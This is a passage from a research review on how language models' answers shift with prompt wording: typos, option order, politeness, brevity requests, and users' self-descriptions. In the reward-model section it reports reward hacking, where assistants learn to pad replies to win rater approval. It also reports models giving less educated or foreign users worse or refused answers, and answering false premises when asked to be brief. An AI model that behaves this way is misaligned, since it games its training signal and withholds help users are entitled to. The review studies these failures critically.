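Paraphrases lowered scores very little except for GPT-5, whose drop had a 95% interval of 0.7 to 12.4 points. Padding lowered the open models' scores far more than those of the two commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 even gained 1.5 points when the padding was spaces.

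Every model performed worse when words were garbled, but the garbling was severe, with each word having a 50% chance of getting a typo by default. An AI judge found that the information needed to answer had survived in 99.8% of 2,400 altered questions, so the edits didn't change what the user needed, though they made the questions much harder to read. People also read misspelt text less well. Lighter damage may have little effect. Alkaeed cites a test in which GPT-4's score on clinical questions stayed the same after three changes to individual characters.

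Some of the losses may also come from answers that the scoring program failed to find. Surprisingly, Qwen3 32B outscored both commercial models on the unaltered questions. A separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 excluded every question with an unreadable answer. The model then scored 92% on unaltered questions, and typos, missing small words and extra spaces lowered that score by an average of 2.8 points. The average drop for the same three edits in the main results was 5.1 points. The two analyses weight the benchmarks differently, so unreadable answers may not explain the whole difference.

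*Brittlebench* also reports that a single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Some of these changes may be noise, because each version ran only once and any swap between two models with similar scores counts as a change. Adding spaces around punctuation left the ranking nearly intact (a rank correlation of 0.91), while padding with line breaks changed it much more (0.63).

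The suite's main measure, the *brittleness score*, is the share of the variance in correctness that arises within questions, between versions of the prompt. Wang splits the variance the same way, but uses repeated runs instead of versions of the prompt. The score was about half for most of the open models and a little over a quarter for the commercial ones.

Answers change less often than these shares might suggest. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and a quarter of that is 0.04. The expected rate at which answers to two randomly drawn versions differ is twice that, or 8% of questions. With a brittleness score of one half, the rate would be 16%. Because there were no reruns, these rates include the noise floor, and harsher edits would raise them.

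In some of the newest results, the order of options very rarely changed a model's answer. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) rotated the options of short classification questions so that each option appeared once in every position, and counted a flip if any rotation changed the answer. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, flipped on 1 of 106 questions about sentiment, 2 of 82 about hardware faults and none of 58 about support tickets.

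Gemma answered these easy questions correctly about 97 to 99% of the time. Another model had written the questions and then answered them without seeing the intended answers, and Khan and L discarded every question on which its answer differed from the intended one. This removed ambiguous questions but also some valid, hard ones. The result shows that the order of options can have almost no effect on a current open model when it can answer the questions reliably. It doesn't show how order affects the same model when it can't.

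### Why the figures differ so much

The figures range from 76 points down to about 1% of questions partly because they measure different things. The 76 points are the worst case among the many tasks and formats Sclar and colleagues tested, and the median in the same experiment was 7.5 points. The gaps for GPT-4 come from option orders chosen with knowledge of the answers, while Gemma's flip rate is calculated over all questions.

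Few-shot prompts also use formatting in a way that most chats don't. The examples show the model what an answer should look like and where it should go, so a strange separator can obscure the pattern the model is supposed to continue. But solved examples can also reduce sensitivity to formatting. In *Brittlebench*, they increased the loss caused by quotation marks from 16.5 to 27.3 points for Qwen3 8B but reduced it from 6.7 to 4.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

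Scoring matters at least as much, as Hua and colleagues showed, and so does the difficulty of the questions. A model that gets 99% of questions right is less likely to change its answers than one that scores 57% on abstract algebra. The later experiments used newer models, but they also changed the prompts, the edits and the scoring, so comparing headline figures can't show how much the models have improved.

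### How position can decide an answer

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka propose that order matters when a model is unsure which of its leading candidates is right and also has some preference for certain positions, which may vary with the question. Both are needed, because a model with a strong preference for position A could still answer every easy question correctly, and an unsure model with no preference would give the same answer in every order, apart from noise.

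Suppose that listing an option first doubles its odds of being chosen over its rival, and listing it last halves them. If content alone favours option X over option Y by 1.5 to 1, the odds for X are 3 to 1 when it comes first and 0.75 to 1 when it comes last, so the model's preferred option changes with the order. If content favours X by 20 to 1, the odds are 40 to 1 or 10 to 1, and the model favours X either way. In general, the order changes the answer only when the model's preference for a position is stronger than its preference based on content.

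Several of their results fit this account. The sensitivity gap was larger on benchmarks where the models made more errors. Over 60% of the questions on which GPT-4 was sensitive to order were also sensitive for InstructGPT, and many had two similar leading options. One of them asks what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale, and both "overpriced" and "expensive" are reasonable answers. When the researchers asked the models whether more than one option was highly probable, they said yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions. (This would be stronger evidence alongside the rate for questions that were not sensitive.)

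Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also asked GPT-4 to rank the options and then removed all but its top two. On the common-sense questions, the right answer was among the two 95.1% of the time, yet accuracy stayed at 84.2%. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 favors options in certain positions. It does suggest that the difficulty lies in choosing between the two, but a model that chose the wrong option regardless of its position would produce the same result.

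Moving the two leading options is a more direct test. Putting one first and the other last, and then swapping them, reproduced 62.9% of GPT-4's sensitivity gap on the common-sense questions. When the researchers kept the two side by side in fixed places and shuffled only the other options, 22.7% of the gap remained. So most of the effect came from the positions of those two options.

Khan and L isolated the preference for certain positions in Laya, a small model that scores listed options and can't write text. They gave it 12 options with identical descriptions and assigned the option letters at random. A model with no position preference would give each position 8.3%, but Laya gave them between 4% and 18%. On real questions, at least one reordering of the options changed Laya's answer 25.8% of the time. The rate was 54% for the third of questions on which Laya was least confident, 16% for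 the middle third and 8% for the most confident third. Laya works differently from an assistant, but the account predicts this pattern.

### Are the shifts mostly on hard questions?

The results by confidence suggest that they are, at least for option order. Laya's accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it seems. It averaged 41.6% on questions where its answer changed between orders and 78.6% on the rest, but an answer that changes can't be right in every order, so part of this difference follows by definition.

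Xie, Liang and colleagues (*Beyond Prompt Engineering*, 2026) studied open-ended requests by having a model rewrite 12,000 instructions in ten ways each. They sent all 132,000 prompts, including the originals, to Qwen-plus, and another model graded the replies from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average grades had more stable grades, and the relation was strong (R² = 0.70). Some such relation was to be expected, because one very bad reply both lowers an instruction's average and widens its range of grades. Some of the rewrites also added irrelevant background or made the request vaguer, and a vaguer request may reasonably get a different answer.

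Xie and colleagues also report that stable instructions tended to use technical terms and to state exactly what to do. "Validate function parameters" is more specific than "Check the inputs". So a request may sometimes be hard for a model because the user hasn't made the need clear.

A control experiment by Cacioli seems to contradict the account of order effects. Cacioli gave three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters 2,000 difficult questions with ten options each, then rotated the options. The models got only 38 to 45% right, so they must have been unsure about many questions, yet rotation changed their accuracy by less than 0.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

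But average accuracy is a poor test of a position preference. If the right answers are spread over all ten positions before and after rotation, a model that favours position E will gain on some questions and lose on about as many others, so its average accuracy will change little. In the original order, all three models spread their choices almost evenly over the ten letters, which is better evidence against a strong preference. Weaker preferences that differ from question to question could still change close decisions. Cacioli also suggests that rotation may be a milder test than full shuffling because it leaves most options next to the same neighbours.

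### How typos and formats affect the output

A model receives text as *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words. A typo can replace one familiar token with several unusual ones, so two prompts that look nearly the same to a reader may be quite different as input. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, examined what happens next in models of up to 4 billion parameters. They compared pairs of prompts with the same meaning and derived an approximate limit on how far the model's output could differ between them:

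|change in log-probability of the answer| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖difference between internal states‖

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the internal state. An image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison brought pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its stages. In the language models, prompts with the same meaning moved further apart from layer to layer, so the limit stayed high. Sensitivity fell when Liu and Chu forced the internal states of two such prompts to match at some layer.

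A high limit allows large shifts but doesn't mean that they occur. The approximation is also reliable only when the internal states are close together, and in the later layers they no longer were. Liu and Chu also found that the prompt template usually moved the scores for possible next tokens more than the question did, which may be their most useful finding for interpreting the format experiments. This makes sense if the template largely determines what kind of token comes next, such as a letter, a word or a line break. It would also explain why format effects are so large when answers are scored only by the next token.

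In programming tasks, typos can lower a model's score by breaking its code. *Brittlebench* altered the prompts of HumanEval, where automatic tests run each program that the model writes. Garbling the words cut the score of Qwen3 32B from 37.2% to 0.9% and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The programs suggest that the models still understood at least part of the task. If an edit splits the name "number" into "numbe r", the model may copy the broken name into its program and return "numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". The intended calculation is still visible, but a name can't contain a space, so the program can't run and fails every test.

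This edit probably doesn't even count as need-irrelevant. A stray space changes nothing in ordinary prose, but it can change what code means or make it invalid. Programmers also usually want the names in a prompt reused exactly. The model was still at fault for not repairing a name that can't work, but the sharp drop in scores greatly exaggerates how much of the request it misunderstood.

The results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, are harder to explain. Padding left the wording of the problems unchanged, but it cut Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5% and Llama 3.3 70B's only from 53.8% to 49.2%. *Brittlebench* attributes Qwen's drop to unstable reasoning. An automatic scorer that missed the final number in many replies would produce the same drop, so we would need to read the replies to tell which explanation is right.

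### Whether size, reasoning and later training help

Early results suggested that larger models were no less sensitive to formatting. Sclar and colleagues found large differences in scores between formats even with LLaMA-2-70B and with a model trained to follow instructions. Su and colleagues found that changing the separator moved Llama 3.1 70B's score on common-sense questions by 40 points, compared with 29 for the 8B version.

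The newer results depend on the kind of edit. In *Brittlebench*, going from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B halved the loss from padding (from 21.6 to 10.5 points) and cut the loss from added text by almost two thirds, but the loss from garbled words fell only from 9.4 to 7.1. Llama 3.3 70B, a later release of the same size, lost less to padding (6.7) and added text (1.9) but no less to garbled words (7.5). *Brittlebench* concludes that the commercial models are about as sensitive as the open ones. Its figures support this for garbled words but not for padding, where Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 lost less than 2 points and every open model lost more than 5.

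Reasoning step by step before answering reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from three kinds of garbling only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. An AI judge rated its reasoning slightly lower on the garbled questions. The test covered one model and one way of eliciting reasoning, so the results may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

Khan and L have direct evidence that training can reduce the shifts caused by option order. They trained Laya further on 2,818 questions, with the options either in a fixed order or in a new random order each time. The fixed order reduced the flip rate from 25.8% to 11.4%, and random orders reduced it to 7.2%, though results varied by a few points between training runs. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice on similar questions, which also raised accuracy from 69% to 86%. When all 12 options were identical, the model trained on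 random orders still gave the most likely position 2.2 times the probability of the least likely. It still had some position bias, but on real questions the content now usually outweighed it.

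## Politeness, tone and cues about answer length

Unlike a comma, a "please" or an insult has social meaning. People tend to help a polite stranger more readily than a rude one, and a model trained on what people write and approve of could have learned to do the same. The cue-following reading therefore predicts that politeness should push answers in a consistent direction, which is more specific than its prediction for separators.

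### Does rudeness help or hurt?

Early results suggested that rudeness lowers scores. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had native speakers rank them as a check. In English, three models answered 5,700 MMLU questions at every level. From the politest level to the rudest, GPT-3.5's score fell from 60.0% to 51.9%, and the score of the chat version of Llama 2 70B fell from 55.1% to 28.4%. GPT-4's score hardly changed (75.8% and 76.5%). Its best and worst scores, 79.1% and 73.9%, came from neighbouring levels near the middle of the scale. Each level had only one wording, so this gap suggests that the particular words affected GPT-4's score more than their politeness did.

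In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) found the opposite. They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, history and science, then worded each one in five tones. A very polite version might open with "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one with "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" ChatGPT-4o answered every version ten times. Its average accuracy rose with each step towards rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 82.2% for neutral and 84.8% for very rude ones.

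The four-point difference amounts to two of the 50 questions. Dobariya and Kumar report very small p-values, but they calculated them across ten runs of the same 50 questions. Such a test can show that the same model would probably repeat the result on those questions, but not that rudeness would help with others. If the rude wording corrected two wrong answers and did no harm elsewhere, a test that treats the questions as the sample would give a p-value of 0.5, which is the chance that two coin tosses land on the same side. With a difference this small, even one or two errors in the answer key, which ChatGPT supplied, could matter.

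The result didn't replicate on the same questions either. In a longer paper with the same main title, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) put the 50 questions to GPT-4o again, ten times per tone. GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts, 82.6% with very rude ones and 80.4% with neutral ones, the lowest score of any tone.

They also tested four models on 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject, and added flattery ("you are never wrong") and threats ("I will destroy you"). The table shows average accuracy in percent for five of the seven tones.

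| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

Threats lowered GPT-5 nano's score by 11 points but coincided with the best score for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Very rude prompts raised Flash Lite's score from 84% to 92% on the set of 50 questions but lowered it from 70.9% to 67.0% on the set of 570.

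*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used the polite and rude phrases from the first of these papers with 1,446 questions from six subjects. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout answered each version ten times. They scored lower with very rude prompts than with neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and higher in 5, but nearly all the gaps were under 3 points. Only 4 of the 54 comparisons between tones were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. The clearest effect was in Llama 4 Scout, which scored 1.9 points lower on the humanities questions when the prompt was very rude than when it was neutral (95% interval 0.7 to 3.1). This kind of rudeness may therefore lower some models' scores by a point or two.

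In *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), a later comparison across languages, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues wrote 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, called the PLUM corpus, and collected 22,500 replies from five models. The prompts ranged from friendly requests through plain commands to taunts such as "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works?" Some conversations began with polite or impolite exchanges. The replies were scored from 0 to 1, but not for accuracy. In English, the tone of the prompt had no reliable effect across models, though replies scored 0.03 higher after a polite conversation than after an impolite one. In Hindi, neither the prompt's tone nor the earlier conversation had a reliable effect. In Spanish, replies to taunts scored 0.07 higher than replies to friendly requests.

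Mehta and colleagues interpret the Spanish result as a sign that the models have absorbed a cultural preference for directness. But their score averages eight automatic measures, such as grammar, readability and the similarity of neighbouring sentences, none of which measures accuracy. A wrong explanation of entanglement in short, clear sentences could score well. The experiment is better evidence that tone affects the style of a reply than that it affects how well the reply serves the user.

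### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they use the same label for different wording. The rudest English prompt in the 2024 experiment called the model a scumbag, which is harsher than "poor creature". At the other politeness levels, GPT-3.5 scored between 57.1% and 60.0%, with no steady rise or fall as politeness increased. The threats that Dobariya and Kumar added in 2026 are closer to the 2024 insult, and they lowered the scores of three of the four models. Severe abuse may therefore lower scores even when mild rudeness doesn't.

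Small samples can explain much of the rest. Suppose a polite opening changes whether the answer is right on 10% of questions, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. On 50 questions, that means five changes, which typically shift the score by about two questions, or 4.5 points, in either direction. The typical shift is about 1.3 points on 570 questions and 0.4 on 5,700. Even if rudeness had no general tendency to help or hurt, one 50-question experiment could easily show a 4-point gain from it and the next a 4-point loss. The 1.3-point gain that Gemini 2.5 Flash showed under threats is also of this size, but the 11-point loss for GPT-5 nano is much larger.

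Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may change how much a model reasons before it answers. They found that Flash Lite's response times varied by up to 40% between tones, but they call the idea speculative. A simpler possibility is that a threatening prompt sometimes produces an objection instead of an answer letter, which their program would count as a wrong answer.

### Large effects on single questions

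In *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues in a Wharton School research group tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. They asked each question 100 times with each version of the prompt, enough to examine questions individually. One version began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

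On one question, "please" raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 61 points, and on another it lowered it by 63. At least 20 of the 198 questions had gaps of 22 points or more. If the runs were independent, chance should produce a gap that large on fewer than one. The gains and losses nearly cancelled, and averaged over all questions, the two versions of the prompt differed significantly in only one comparison. In that comparison, GPT-4o mini answered about 6% more of the questions correctly in a majority of runs when the prompt said "please". GPT-4o answered about 4% fewer correctly, which could be chance.

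The third report in the series, also from 2025, tested threats and offers of a tip. It generally found no significant effect on average, but again found large differences on individual questions.

Even a weak reaction to the word "please" can produce swings of 60 points. Meincke and colleagues set the temperature to zero. At that setting, a slight change in probability can reverse a choice between two nearly tied answers in most of the runs. GPT-4o got fewer than half of these questions right in a majority of runs, so there were probably many near-ties. In the experiments by Dobariya and Kumar and by Cai and colleagues, the prompts also told the models to reply with a letter and not explain, so the models couldn't work through a close decision in the reply.

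These results are a problem for the need-tracking reading, because the user needs the same thing under both prompts. But both prompts make it obvious that the user wants the correct option, and the model fails at working out which option that is. The swings are clearer evidence of unreliable problem-solving than of a poor estimate of the user's need.

They don't fit the cue-following reading well either, and brittleness is a simpler explanation. If polite requests had gone with better answers in training, "please" should help on most questions, and if commands had gone with better answers, it should hurt on most. The cue could instead be "please" combined with something else in the question, if training happened to link some combinations with good answers. But unless we can predict which questions "please" will help with, that explanation would fit any pattern of results.

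The drop in Llama 2's score is more likely to reflect a learned cue. Yin and colleagues also tested the base model, before developers trained it on sample replies and human ratings. Between the politest and rudest prompts, the base model's accuracy fell from 54.7% to 51.2%, while the chat version's fell from 55.1% to 28.4%, so that training probably created most of the reaction. Most of the chat version's drop came at the last step, where the prompt contained the insult. In a separate test on stereotypes, the chat version often refused to answer the rudest prompts and gave long reasons, which suggests that refusals also caused much of the drop on MMLU. Developers may well want an assistant to object to abuse, but the user still needed the answer.

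### When the user asks for a short answer

Unlike "please", a request for brevity usually states part of what the user needs. An assistant that writes the same amount with or without the request has failed to use good evidence. A change in length therefore suggests that the assistant is tracking the user's needs, although "briefly" is also an easy cue to learn.

Models can follow requests for a specific length fairly closely. Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, asked GPT-4-Turbo what earthing is and requested a reply of 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300 tokens. The replies had 118, 152, 211, 237 and 306. They cite these misses as evidence that prompts can't control costs precisely, which is a fair point for a company that pays by the token. But four of the five replies were within 6% of the requested length, which is close enough for an ordinary reader.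 The test used a single question, so it shows only that the model can do this.

A request for brevity can also affect an answer's accuracy, which it should leave unchanged. In 2025, the company Giskard reported that instructions to be concise made most of the models tested on its Phare benchmark less factually reliable. In the worst cases, their resistance to hallucination (making up false information) fell by 20%. Giskard attributes this to the space a good rebuttal takes. If a question contains a false assumption, a model that has to be brief may answer as if the assumption were true instead of correcting it.

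A short answer can reasonably omit some details and caveats, but many corrections are short. If a user asks for a brief explanation of why Sydney became the capital of Australia, a model can answer, "It didn't; the capital is Canberra." If it invents a reason instead, the request for brevity has changed the facts as well as the length, which is the same kind of mistake as giving a nurse a different maximum dose.

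### Length that nobody asked for

Tone can also affect the length of an answer when the user hasn't mentioned length. Alavi and colleagues took 15,961 real requests to ChatGPT and had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite each in the opposite tone, keeping the meaning and changing the length by at most five tokens. The same model then answered both versions. After adjustment for prompt length, answers to the non-polite versions were about 14 tokens longer.

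"Non-polite" here covers every request without a marker of politeness, such as "Find me a stevia-free chocolate protein powder", not only rude ones. The comparison is therefore mostly between plain requests and the same requests with a "please" or a "could you". The 14-token difference is also small, at roughly ten words, or 3% of the average reply of about 490 tokens. By comparison, replies to the shortest and longest requests in the test on earthing differed by 188 tokens.

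Alavi and colleagues also had 401 people rate the quality of replies to 20 pairs of prompts. The average was 5.26 out of 7 for polite prompts and 5.37 for non-polite ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra words therefore added cost but made little difference to rated quality.

With almost 16,000 pairs, the difference in length is unlikely to be due to chance, but politeness may not be the whole cause. Only 21% of the original requests were polite, so most of the polite versions were rewrites by GPT-4-Turbo, while most of the non-polite ones were people's own words. If rewriting made the prompts slightly clearer or more conventional, that could also have shortened the replies. Repeating the experiment with only rewritten prompts in both tones would separate the effect of politeness from the effect of rewriting.

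Yin and colleagues found roughly the reverse in a different task. They asked for summaries of two to three sentences, and in English the summaries became shorter as the prompts became less polite. With GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the summaries grew longer again at the rudest level. They speculate that polite language is common in instructions and other long texts, and that heated arguments also run long. Since the two experiments disagree, the effect of politeness on length seems to depend on the task, the model and the exact words rather than on one general link the models learned.

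### How a preference for length becomes a habit

A much better understood reason for assistants to write at length is that raters may favour the longer of two replies that are about equally good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their training signal, notes that people often find complex answers hard to evaluate. A long reply looks thorough, and checking whether it is right takes much more effort than noticing its length. Longer replies are also often more complete, so the preference is partly justified.

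Developers can't have people rate every reply during training, so they usually train a *reward model* to predict the ratings. It gives each reply a score r, and a common method fits the scores so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If raters choose the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time, the reward model fits their choices best by scoring the longer reply ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41 higher. The model cannot distinguish this extra approval from approval for quality.

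The developers then train the assistant to earn high scores without moving too far from the model they started with. A number β sets the penalty for moving away. In the usual form of this training, the best possible result is

P(reply after training) ∝ P(reply before training) × exp(r / β)

Suppose that the assistant gave long and short replies equally often before training, and that their scores differ only because of length. With β = 1, the trained assistant would give long replies 60% of the time, as often as raters prefer them. With β = 0.1, the odds of a long reply would rise by a factor of about 58, and the assistant would give long replies 98% of the time. A mild preference among raters can thus lead the assistant to give long replies almost every time. Real training does not fully reach this theoretical result and involves many other features, but the direction is the same.

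Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that this happens in practice. In three settings, most of the improvement in reward during training came from longer replies. When they replaced the reward model with a score for length alone, training still produced most of the usual improvement on later evaluations. The second finding is more troubling because it means the evaluations rewarded length too.

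Many such evaluations use a language model as judge. In AlpacaEval, a popular one, the judge compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, and the score is how often the model wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced a length-controlled version. They fitted a statistical model of the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one input, and used it to estimate the win rate if both replies had been equally long. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on replies, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the judge favoured length more than the voters did, though the voters may have favoured it too.

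### Whether the bias persists

Length still influenced reward models in 2026, though not always in favour of long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on solutions to GSM8K maths problems. A language model had rewritten some solutions to be two to three times longer while keeping the same final answer. Each reward model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. The table shows how often it chose the correct one.

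| Reward model | Correct solution is the short one (%) | Correct solution is the long one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

DeBERTa shows the familiar bias towards longer answers. The other four reward models did better, by 8 to 25 points, when the correct solution was short. They could be biased towards short answers, perhaps because their developers had tried to correct for the old bias. But lengthening a wrong solution also gives a reward model more chances to detect the error, and padding a correct one can make it worse. An assistant trained with one of these four models might learn to give shorter maths solutions. We can't infer from maths how the models would score a long reply to a request for advice.

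A correction for length almost closed the gap for Skywork-Qwen-8B (84.5% and 81.4%) without making it worse at recognising correct solutions. With the same correction, DeBERTa chose the correct solution only about 46% of the time in both cases, slightly below chance, so the correction had apparently removed more than the bias.

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the preference for length persists across training methods, including newer ones. The paper reports a strong length bias even in reward models that grade a solution step by step, where the length of each step distorts the score. However, the table suggests that the direction of the bias now depends on the reward model.

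### Why length is more direct evidence than tone

A preference for long replies is better evidence for part of the cue-following reading than most of the results on tone, though it isn't a shift in the sense used so far, because length is a property of the reply and not of the prompt. On the cue-following reading, training rewards features that go with approval, whether or not they serve the user. Researchers can observe the preference for length in both the ratings and the reward model, and predict how the assistant's replies will change. They can also intervene, as Singhal and colleagues did when they rewarded length alone. Nobody has identified a pattern of approval that would explain why "please" helps on one physics question and hurts on the next.

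But an assistant that habitually writes too much may still estimate what the user needs. It could work out correctly that a user wants to know whether two medicines are safe together, give the right answer, and then add three paragraphs because raters liked long replies. The strong version of the cue-following reading would need further evidence, such as the assistant adding as much padding when a user clearly needs a quick answer about a pan of burning oil as when a user asks for a detailed guide.

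## What users say about who they are

People often tell an assistant something about themselves, such as their job, their education or where they come from, and this can reasonably change the style or depth of an answer. An assistant asked why ice floats might tell a ten-year-old that water takes up more room when it freezes, and a chemist that hydrogen bonds hold the molecules in an open lattice. Both explanations are right, and each suits its reader. Changing an answer in this way is *adaptation* if the self-description is real evidence of what the user needs.

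A user's remark about who they are can also change which facts the assistant gives. This may serve the user better when the request is open-ended, such as a nurse's question about a medicine. But if a question has only one right answer and two users get different answers, at least one of them has received *degraded help*.

A third possible effect is lower accuracy for one group of users. The facts in the answers can change without lowering overall accuracy, because gains on some questions may offset losses on others.

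### Short biographies before exam questions

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether three older models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, gave some users worse help. They put a short first-person biography before multiple-choice questions and compared the scores with those for the questions alone. They used the 817 questions in TruthfulQA and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ.

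One biography describes Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist with a Harvard PhD who plays the violin. Another describes Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling, writes imperfect English and likes repairing old cars. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies that differed only in education, one pair for the United States and one for Iran. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

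| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
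| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

On SciQ, Claude scored 2.4 points lower for the less educated American user than for the more educated one, and 25.5 points lower for the less educated Iranian user than for the more educated one. Claude answered many of the same questions correctly for other users, so it could have answered them for these users too. Questions that Claude declined to answer count as not correct, so these gaps include withheld answers as well as wrong ones. Another experiment used six low-education biographies, for a man and a woman from each of three countries, and all six lowered Claude's score on both tests, so the finding doesn't depend on a single biography.

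GPT-4 hardly reacted to the four biographies in the table. The six others lowered its SciQ score by 2 to 3 points.

Llama's results don't show a penalty for low education. Its SciQ score fell further with the educated American's biography than with the less educated one's, and its TruthfulQA score rose with all four biographies. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues instead used biographies adapted from the web pages of real PhD students, Llama scored between 89.1% and 90.8% on SciQ, slightly better than with no biography. An educated biography therefore lowered its score by 21 points in one version but didn't lower it in the other. The PhD students' biographies were mostly about research, while those in the table included hobbies and interests, which may have distracted a small model.

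Some of Claude's replies suggest a reason for its losses. After one biography of a foreign user with little schooling, Claude answered a question about investing and inflation as if it were the villager, saying "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." The prompt contained only the biography, a question and an instruction to pick one of the options, and a model trained to continue text may take the biography as a description of the character it should play. In another reply, Claude correctly identified a bar graph but explained it in imitation broken English, a change of style that hardly served the user.

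We don't know how much of the 26-point drop came from this kind of role-play. Such role-play would be a serious failure to help, but it is different from deciding that an uneducated person should get a worse answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also warn that their biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the effects, and that people don't often use assistants this way.

### Stating an identity and sounding like one

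Alexei's biography states his background and also shows it through his English, so a model could be reacting to either one. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) separated the two for two newer open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The models had to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics.

In three versions of the prompt, the user wrote in standard English and said he was a White, Black or Singaporean man and a sales executive. In two others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English or in Singlish, the informal English of Singapore. The sixth version was a plain instruction in standard English. The Wikipedia text was the same in all six.

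Haq and Saldías used an automatic score, BERTScore, to measure how close each reply was in meaning to the original Wikipedia sentence. Replies to users who said they were Black scored 0.0084 lower than replies to users who said they were White, and replies to users who said they were Singaporean scored 0.0097 lower. Compared with the plain instruction, writing in African American English lowered the score by only 0.0033, and writing in Singlish raised it by 0.0066.

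They also had a classifier estimate how negatively each reply portrayed the people in it, compared with the Wikipedia text. Replies to self-declared Black and Singaporean users were slightly less negative than replies to White users, while replies to prompts in the two dialects were slightly more negative than replies to the plain instruction. So the direction of the effect depended on how the user signalled the identity.

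This confirms, in newer models, that a stated identity can change the content of an answer. The three declared identities differ by a single word, so comparing them is much cleaner than comparing two long biographies. The results also add to the 2024 findings by showing that a model need not react to a group in one consistent way. If Gemma and Qwen had simply inferred that the user was Singaporean and answered accordingly, a declaration and a dialect should have changed the answers in the same direction. Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training has made the models react to explicit identity words. That would fit the view that assistants only follow cues, but a dialect isn't equivalent to a declaration, because it also suggests that the user wants an informal answer.

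But an informal tone doesn't reliably get better treatment. Haq and Saldías cite an earlier experiment that found nearly the opposite pattern. Models such as GPT-4 portrayed African Americans positively when the text mentioned race, but made negative associations when only the dialect implied it.

The effects in *Dialect vs Demographics* are also small, and a reply can be accurate without being close to Wikipedia, since most openings have many true completions. Some replies did differ in the facts they gave. For a sentence about the politician Jesse Jackson Jr., replies to self-declared Black and Singaporean users were mostly vague, with phrases like "legal trouble", while replies to prompts in the dialects mentioned his corruption conviction and his time in prison. A reader would probably want to know about the conviction. But the experiment collected only one reply per model, prompt and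 version, so any single pair of replies could differ by chance. The averages over thousands of replies are more reliable.

Refusals also varied with what users said about themselves. Claude 3 Opus declined 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no biography. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to leave the sentence uncompleted for users who said they were Black than for those who said they were White. In those cases it usually replied conversationally, for example by asking for the full prompt.

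### Names in ordinary use

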